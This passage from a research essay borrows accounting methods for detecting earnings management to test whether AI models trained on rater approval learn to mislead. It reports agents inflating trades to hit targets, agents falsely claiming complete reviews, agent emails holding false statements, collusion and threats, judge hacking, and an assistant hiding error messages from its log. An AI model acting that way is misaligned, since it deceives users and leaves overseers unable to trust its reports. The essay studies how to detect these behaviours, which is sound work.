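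In a separate test with two GPT-6 Astra agents, the researchers added one sentence to the revenue-target instructions, warning that an external auditor would review every transaction and report any trade not at a fair market price. Inflated trades occurred in all three runs without the warning and in none of the three runs with it. If the warning had no effect, all three affected runs would fall in the group without it by chance one time in 20.

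After the warning, the agents tried to reach the target by selling real coffee below cost. The first roaster's average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, and a small profit became a loss of about $2,100. The move to below-cost sales resembles the shift to real earnings management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The agents may also have read the warning as an instruction, since it identified the trades an auditor would object to. A sentence prohibiting such trades as fraud, without mentioning an auditor, stopped them just as completely. So we can't tell whether the agents responded to the risk of getting caught or to a hint about what was acceptable.

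CoffeeBench shows that some models respond to an incentive by distorting the figures it depends on, and change their method when the checks change. But the incentive came from the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training rewarded either model for misleading a rater.

### What agents report about their own actions

A user who reads only an agent's final message often can't tell what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then compared each agent's final report with the record of its actions. Twelve models completed 1,140 reviews.

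In 67.9% of these reviews, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening one. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

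Task difficulty is a weaker excuse here than for a bad-debt forecast. The files were short enough for every model to process, and when the agent wrote its report, it had access to a record of which files it had opened. But an agent can overlook something in a long record, just as an accountant can overlook a letter about a bankrupt customer.

The direction of the errors might help separate these explanations. An agent that had merely lost track should sometimes report that it had skipped files when it had read them all. Smyth and colleagues did not look for this error because they put every complete review into one category, regardless of what the agent reported. They also did not compare claims that a user could easily check with claims that a user could not, so their results show that false reports are common where users are unlikely to check, but not whether they are more common there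 than elsewhere.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. It classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that includes false statements of fact, which were the largest group, as well as manipulation, collusion and threats. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, which could mean that agents misbehave more under pressure. Li and colleagues note that this is an association and may have other causes.

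Their count of false statements shares a weakness with the SEC's enforcement cases: both include only what investigators could prove. The researchers compared claims about prices, stock and past actions with the simulator's records. They left out most claims about cash because an agent's balance changed during the day and the comparison had flagged too many honest statements. A misleading statement that no record could contradict might count as manipulation, but not as a false claim. So we can't tell from these counts whether agents prefer to make false claims that nobody can check.

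One simulation produced almost no false reports even though nobody could check them. In *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026), agents acted as traders who reported their positions to a manager who never saw the real ones. In one version, the manager divided money between the traders based on their reports, so a false report might earn a trader more. Traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. They misreported in 23 of 1,200 when a fixed rule moved the money according to what they had really done, so that a false report gained them nothing.

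The minimal model of a manager with two accounts predicts the opposite, because bias should increase when there is something to gain. Most of the false reports in this simulation may therefore have been mistakes. All the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which is much older than the models in CoffeeBench, and none had a numerical target that it could not reach by trading honestly. It is also unclear whether lying would have helped the traders. The manager divided the money again after only three of the four false reports, and on average those traders ended up with slightly less.

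## Using the accounting designs to test AI systems

No published study appears to have applied an accounting test for earnings management to a language model's output. The closest work borrows ideas from fraud auditing but not its tests. In *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) added technical opacity as a fourth condition to the three that auditors associate with fraud. They sorted AI-related fraud into five categories and interviewed auditors from two of the Big Four firms, but did not measure any model's errors. Using the accounting designs to test AI systems would therefore be largely new, though experimenters have already run parts of several.

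### Deciding which claims are checkable

Suppose again that a model answers questions about a 200-page contract, and a rater has five minutes to check each answer. A claim is checkable if raters usually catch a wrong answer in that time, and uncheckable if they usually miss it. A lawyer with a whole day could settle either kind. The tester needs to know the right answer for both kinds, so the test can't cover claims that nobody can settle, which are the ones most like goodwill.

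To sort the claims, the tester can show raters wrong answers and count how many raters catch each one. Pang and colleagues did this for statements about images, with five volunteers per statement. Using different cut-offs for response time changed fewer than 5% of the labels. But with only five people, the same claim could easily get either label. If people catch a particular error 60% of the time, at least four out of five will catch it in 34% of panels, and at most two will in 32%.

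*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates an item's difficulty from lasting differences between raters and from momentary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. A tester wants to measure only the difficulty, and isolating it requires more raters per claim, ideally including some who judge the same claim twice.

The tester should also decide what counts as checkable or uncheckable before training the model. If the tester does this afterward, any error the raters miss will count as uncheckable, and errors will appear concentrated in that category regardless of what the model has learned.

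### Baselines and incentive contrasts

Accounting researchers are suspicious of accruals that the Jones model does not predict. A tester could likewise build a baseline of expected errors. It would predict how often a model should get a claim wrong, based on the length of the contract, the number of clauses involved and the error rate of similar models that were not trained on raters. This requires graded answers from many comparable models. Errors above the baseline are not necessarily misleading, because a badly drafted contract can raise a model's error rate, just as a customer who pays slowly can raise a company's discretionary accruals.

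An **incentive contrast** depends less on predicting errors correctly. The tester trains two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for raters' approval and the other for correct answers. The tester needs both sets of answers and an answer key. Accounting researchers have to worry that companies with different incentives also differ in other ways, and the two training runs can too, for instance in the algorithm.

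Pang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of training algorithm can matter. When they rewarded one model only for correct answers, its obvious errors fell by 58% and its elusive errors by 36%, a gap of about 23 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points with a second common algorithm and about 10 with a third. A tester who trained each copy with a different algorithm could therefore find a 13-point difference between the copies' gaps that had nothing to do with raters.

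Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, made a comparison of this kind using school maths problems. The judges were language models that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang trained two small models against these judges, then repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. Training against one judge raised approval of the larger model's answers from 69% to 90%, while their accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge's reward seems to have held it back.

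The smaller model's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers, which could be chance. So when it didn't improve under a judge, the judge wasn't necessarily the cause. But some judges clearly lowered accuracy. With one, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, compared with 32% at the same stage when correct answers were rewarded.

### Hindsight checks and changes in checking

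An insurer eventually learns what its claims cost, but later events never confirm or refute many of a model's statements. The tester may therefore have to arrange a **hindsight check**, for example by paying a lawyer to spend a day on an answer that raters judged in five minutes. The tester also needs the original answer and a record of the information the model had. A wrong answer, like a wrong insurance reserve, isn't necessarily biased, so it helps to compare models that faced the same questions.

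Checking only the answers that raters approved is also a mistake. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that make its answer look better and 50 that make it look worse, and raters approve 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Then 80% of the approved errors make the answer look better, although the model makes both kinds equally often. This resembles the ex-post problem in studies of insurers, where the errors themselves affect the profit used to sort the companies.

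Ecuador's tax notices changed what companies knew about a check but not their past sales. A tester can make the equivalent **change in checking** for a finished model by asking it the same questions with and without a notice that an expert will review every claim about liability. If the answers differ, the model may be responding to the risk of getting caught, but it may also have treated the notice as an instruction, as the CoffeeBench agents may have done, or worked harder.

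If the answers don't change, that proves little, because a manager can read a notice and reconsider what to report, but training may have left a model with a habit it follows no matter who is checking. To find such a habit, the tester would have to change what raters can check during training and see whether the errors shift.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which either a weak or a strong judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, models earned credit for criteria they had not met before. The share of this new credit that was wrong grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but showed no such trend with the strong one.

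The model may have learned to fool the weak judge, but the same percentages could also appear if it were only running out of easy things to learn. Suppose the weak judge wrongly credits 39 criteria in every period, while genuine improvements fall from 61 to 21. The wrong share of credits then rises from 39% to 65%, although the model fools the judge no more often than before. A tester needs the number of wrong credits as well as their share to distinguish the two explanations.

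### What the model knew

In the UPS case, the most telling evidence was an estimate by the company's own staff. A tester can look for similar **evidence of knowledge** by asking the model the same question when no rater is involved, reading its written reasoning, or using a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that a model believes to be false, without claiming that the model intends to deceive. The paper reports that probes can catch deception that a model does not put into words. But the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their own model did little better than guessing, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

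The main risk is assuming that a model that gives the right answer in one setting held the same belief in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can easily change a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that finds the liability clause when asked directly may not have noticed it while writing a summary.

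Consistency checks, which *AI Deception* (2025) lists as a detection method, can help show whether a model knew its answer was wrong. The tester asks several logically equivalent versions of a question and concludes that the model knew only if it answers nearly all the other versions correctly. A model that fails most versions could still show optimized misleading, which does not require it to know the truth.

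### A worked test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 1,000 checkable questions and 1,000 uncheckable ones, and has the right answer to each. They train one copy of a model on raters' approval and another on the answer key, and keep everything else the same. The table shows two possible results for the copy trained on raters' approval.

| Model | Wrong on checkable claims | Wrong on uncheckable claims |
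|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 40% |
| Trained on answer key | 8% | 24% |
| Trained on raters, if uncheckable errors rise | 7% | 50% |
| Trained on raters, if uncheckable errors stay level | 7% | 40% |

The difference of differences is how much worse the rater-trained copy does than the other copy on uncheckable claims, minus the same comparison on checkable claims:

errors rise: (50 − 24) − (7 − 8) = 27 points

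errors stay level: (40 − 24) − (7 − 8) = 17 points

With this many questions, chance would typically move the result by about 2.4 points, so both results are far too large to be luck in the choice of questions. But a difference of 17 points can arise without the system misleading anyone. Training removed most of the checkable errors because raters caught them, while the uncheckable errors, which raters missed, stayed at their starting rate of 40%. Because the answer key revealed both kinds of error, this selective correction explains the whole difference.

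Selective correction can leave errors in place, but it cannot add any. If uncheckable errors rise from 40% to 50%, the model gets 100 more of these questions wrong than it did before training, which would support the hypothesis of optimized misleading. An investigator who calculated only the difference of differences would have flagged both selective correction and this rise in errors.

The extra errors could still be a side effect of practising only on checkable claims, which might make a model worse at the rest. The tester can check this with a third copy, trained on a partial answer key that grades the checkable claims and ignores the others. This copy gets similar corrections but has no rater to mislead. If its uncheckable errors also rise to 50%, lack of practice is the likelier explanation. If they stay near 40%, the extra errors probably came from the raters' approval.

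This control works only if the questions are separate. Wen and colleagues' reward for programs was also a kind of partial answer key, because it used only each problem's two easiest tests. But the same program had to handle both the easy and the hard cases, so the model could increase its reward by writing code that suited the easy ones.

Tests should report right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a change in refusals can alter the difference of differences. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when language-model judges share a doubt about certain correct answers, the model they train can learn to refuse those questions. Suppose the rater-trained copy starts declining 50 of the checkable questions that it used to get wrong. Its checkable error rate falls by 5 points and the difference of differences grows by 5, although its uncheckable answers have not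 changed.

Wen and colleagues came closest to running this test when they also trained models on correct answers. The people who judged the resulting programs became more confident and better calibrated. But the researchers did not sort questions by how easily people could check them, so their results can't show whether errors moved towards uncheckable claims.

### Do the errors flatter the answer?

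A wrong claim counts as flattering if it makes the model's work look better to a rater than the truth would. A false assurance that nothing limits the supplier's liability is usually flattering, while a false warning of a limit usually isn't. Half the contracts in the test should contain a clause limiting the supplier's liability. If nearly all of them did, even a model that guessed at random would make errors that were mostly false assurances.

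In the invented test, the 1,000 uncheckable answers might contain these errors:

| Model | Flattering errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 220 | 180 |
| Trained on raters, if errors rise | 400 | 100 |
| Trained on raters, if errors stay level | 220 | 180 |

If errors rise in this way, the model makes 180 more flattering errors and 80 fewer other errors. Poor reading alone would not obviously increase one kind and reduce the other.

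The number of flattering errors is a more reliable measure than their share of all errors. Suppose raters notice half of the false warnings but none of the false assurances, and training removes the errors they notice. The 220 flattering errors remain while the others fall from 180 to 90, so the flattering share rises from 55% to 71% even though the model makes no new flattering errors. The confirmation letters that caught more overstatements than understatements could distort company accounts in a similar way.

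The direction of a model's errors can also reveal a change that leaves the error rate the same. If 80 false assurances replaced 80 false warnings, the model would still be wrong on 40% of uncheckable claims, and comparing error rates would show only selective correction. The tester should decide which errors count as flattering before seeing the model's answers, because almost any error can look flattering afterward.

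### Placebo runs and planted flaws

Accounting researchers measured the Jones model's false alarms by running it on accounts to which they had added no manipulation. A tester can measure false alarms in much the same way with a placebo run, applying the whole test to models that never had a rater.

The tester could train, for example, 20 copies on the partial answer key, each with a different random seed, and analyse each one as if raters had trained it. If the test flags 4 of them, its false-alarm rate is about 20%, though with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If this is too expensive with a large model, the tester could start with small ones.

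Some existing experiments contain placebo results. Pang and colleagues' model learned only from reference answers, yet people caught fewer of its errors after training, so a test based on detection rates would have raised a false alarm. Wang found that early in training against judges, accuracy rose on randomly sampled answers but barely changed on the answers to which the models assigned the highest probability. Training on correct answers produced the same early pattern, and Wang concluded that it came from the short training recipe rather than from the models exploiting the judges.

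A test also has to detect misleading behavior when it is present. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Because the flaw was planted, testers can check whether a method finds it. Accounting researchers have added false accruals to real companies' figures, but they have never been able to give a manager a known motive and observe what the manager does.

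A planted flaw is useful only if the model exploits it. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two, so a test that found no exploitation in those two cases would have been right.

### A formal definition of looking better than you are

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical definition that comes close to optimized misleading. They study raters who see only part of what a system does. The overestimation error for each outcome is:

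E⁺ = max(0, value the rater expects − true value)

A system shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference system, if both its average overestimation error and the average value that raters expect from it are higher. In other words, raters are more mistaken in its favour, and the system gains from their mistakes.

In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the user thinks it likely enough that the assistant skipped it, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In a small simulation, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

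Lang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, if the system that looks best to raters is not truly one of the best, training on what raters see leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Overjustification means that the system gives up some real performance to correct raters who underestimate it. For example, an assistant might flood the log with unwanted detail to prove it did its job.

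In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, one of the definition's authors, explained that it deliberately ignores the system's internal mental processes. A system counts if it learns by trial and error to give people false beliefs that serve its objective, whether or not it can reason about what they believe.

When answers are either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject them, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. In the invented test, in the case where errors stay level, suppose raters approve 80% of uncheckable answers whether or not they are right, all correct checkable answers, and 10% of wrong checkable ones.

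| Model | Wrong but approved | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| Trained on answer key | 10.0% | 86.4% |
| Trained on raters, errors level | 16.4% | 86.9% |

The rater-trained copy shows deceptive inflation relative to the copy trained on the answer key, because it scores higher in both columns, but not relative to the model before training, because raters now approve fewer wrong answers. If uncheckable errors had risen to 50%, at least 20% of all answers would have been wrong but approved, and the rater-trained copy would have shown deceptive inflation on either comparison.

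The choice of reference determines whether selective correction alone can count as deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues use the truly best system as their reference, and the nearest practical stand-in is a copy trained on the answer key. Emmons told Filan that they had considered letting people choose any reference but feared a poor choice would distort the meaning. For a test of optimized misleading, the model before training is a better reference, ideally used alongside the copy trained on the partial answer key.

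### What a checker's own record leaves out

Companies that use a model on real contracts usually have no answer key, but they do have a record of which answers their checkers accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such a record cannot, in general, reveal which accepted answers were wrong. They study training in which a verifier, usually an automatic checker, accepts or rejects each answer.

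Suppose a verifier accepts 900 answers out of 1,000. All 900 may be right, or 300 of them may be wrong in ways the verifier can't detect. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way, and the training record is identical. No method that uses only the record can distinguish the two cases. Even if we learn that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell from the record which ones. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also making right ones less likely.

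These proofs assume that the tester knows nothing else about the task. Extra knowledge may help, such as knowing that two accepted answers contradict each other, but more verdicts from the same verifier do not help.

Audits provide the missing information by showing whether some of the accepted answers are right. Moya and colleagues use them to correct the model during training. They find the change to the model that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate is rising. Because total acceptance keeps growing as before, any probability the wrong answers lose must go to right ones.

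One experiment used a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |

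With the verifier alone, 99.4% of answers passed. The recovery is impressive, but the researchers had made the shortcut easy to find and included it in the examples they used to prepare the model. One audited error therefore probably revealed much about the others. Real errors about contracts may have less in common, so the model would learn less from each audit.

The correction can work when only some answers are audited, but the method's guarantees don't cover answers that have no chance of being audited. A developer who audits only the claims that are easy to check leaves the kind of gap that HealthSouth's staff exploited.

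Random audits of hard-to-check claims take a lot of expert time. If a lawyer needs a day to check each answer, auditing 200 answers from a model before training and 200 afterward takes 400 days. With samples of that size, a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50% would only just be statistically significant.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike accounting researchers, testers can randomly choose which topics raters can check. For one copy of a model, for example, they could give raters the relevant page for questions about payment but not for questions about liability, and do the reverse for another copy. If each copy's errors increased on the topic its raters could not check, the topic's difficulty would not explain the increase. A copy can respond to this difference only if it can learn which topics its raters can check.

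Accruals eventually have to reverse, so researchers can look for reversals as a sign of earlier manipulation. Tests of AI systems have no close equivalent, because a model that makes a false claim about a contract may never have to correct it. Testers instead have to pay to have such claims checked afterwards.

Accounting researchers can also study what happens when a manager's bonus changes while the audit stays the same. In the minimal model, the bonus and the audit were separate quantities, k and c. For an AI model trained on raters' verdicts, the same verdict determines both the gain from approval and the penalty from rejection. Doubling the reward for approval also doubles what the model loses when a rater catches an error. This would not reproduce the effect of a larger bonus, so the tester has to change what the reward tracks instead.

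A study of 1,000 companies covers roughly 1,000 management teams, but 1,000 answers from one model all come from a single training run. A quirk of that run can affect every answer, and asking more questions won't average it out. This is another reason to train several copies of the model.

The comparison is weakest on motive. A researcher can read a manager's bonus contract and reasonably assume that the manager wants the money. A tester can also read the reward used to train a model, but the finished model need not have that reward as a goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a system that produces deceptive results from one that chose its behaviour because it was deceptive. It notes that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers.

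An incentive contrast can establish what training rewarded, which is all that optimized misleading requires, but it can't predict what the model will do when the checks change. A manager who wants a bonus and can no longer adjust the bad-debt allowance will probably look for another account, but a model that has only formed a habit of giving reassuring answers may keep giving them, even about clauses its raters have started to read.
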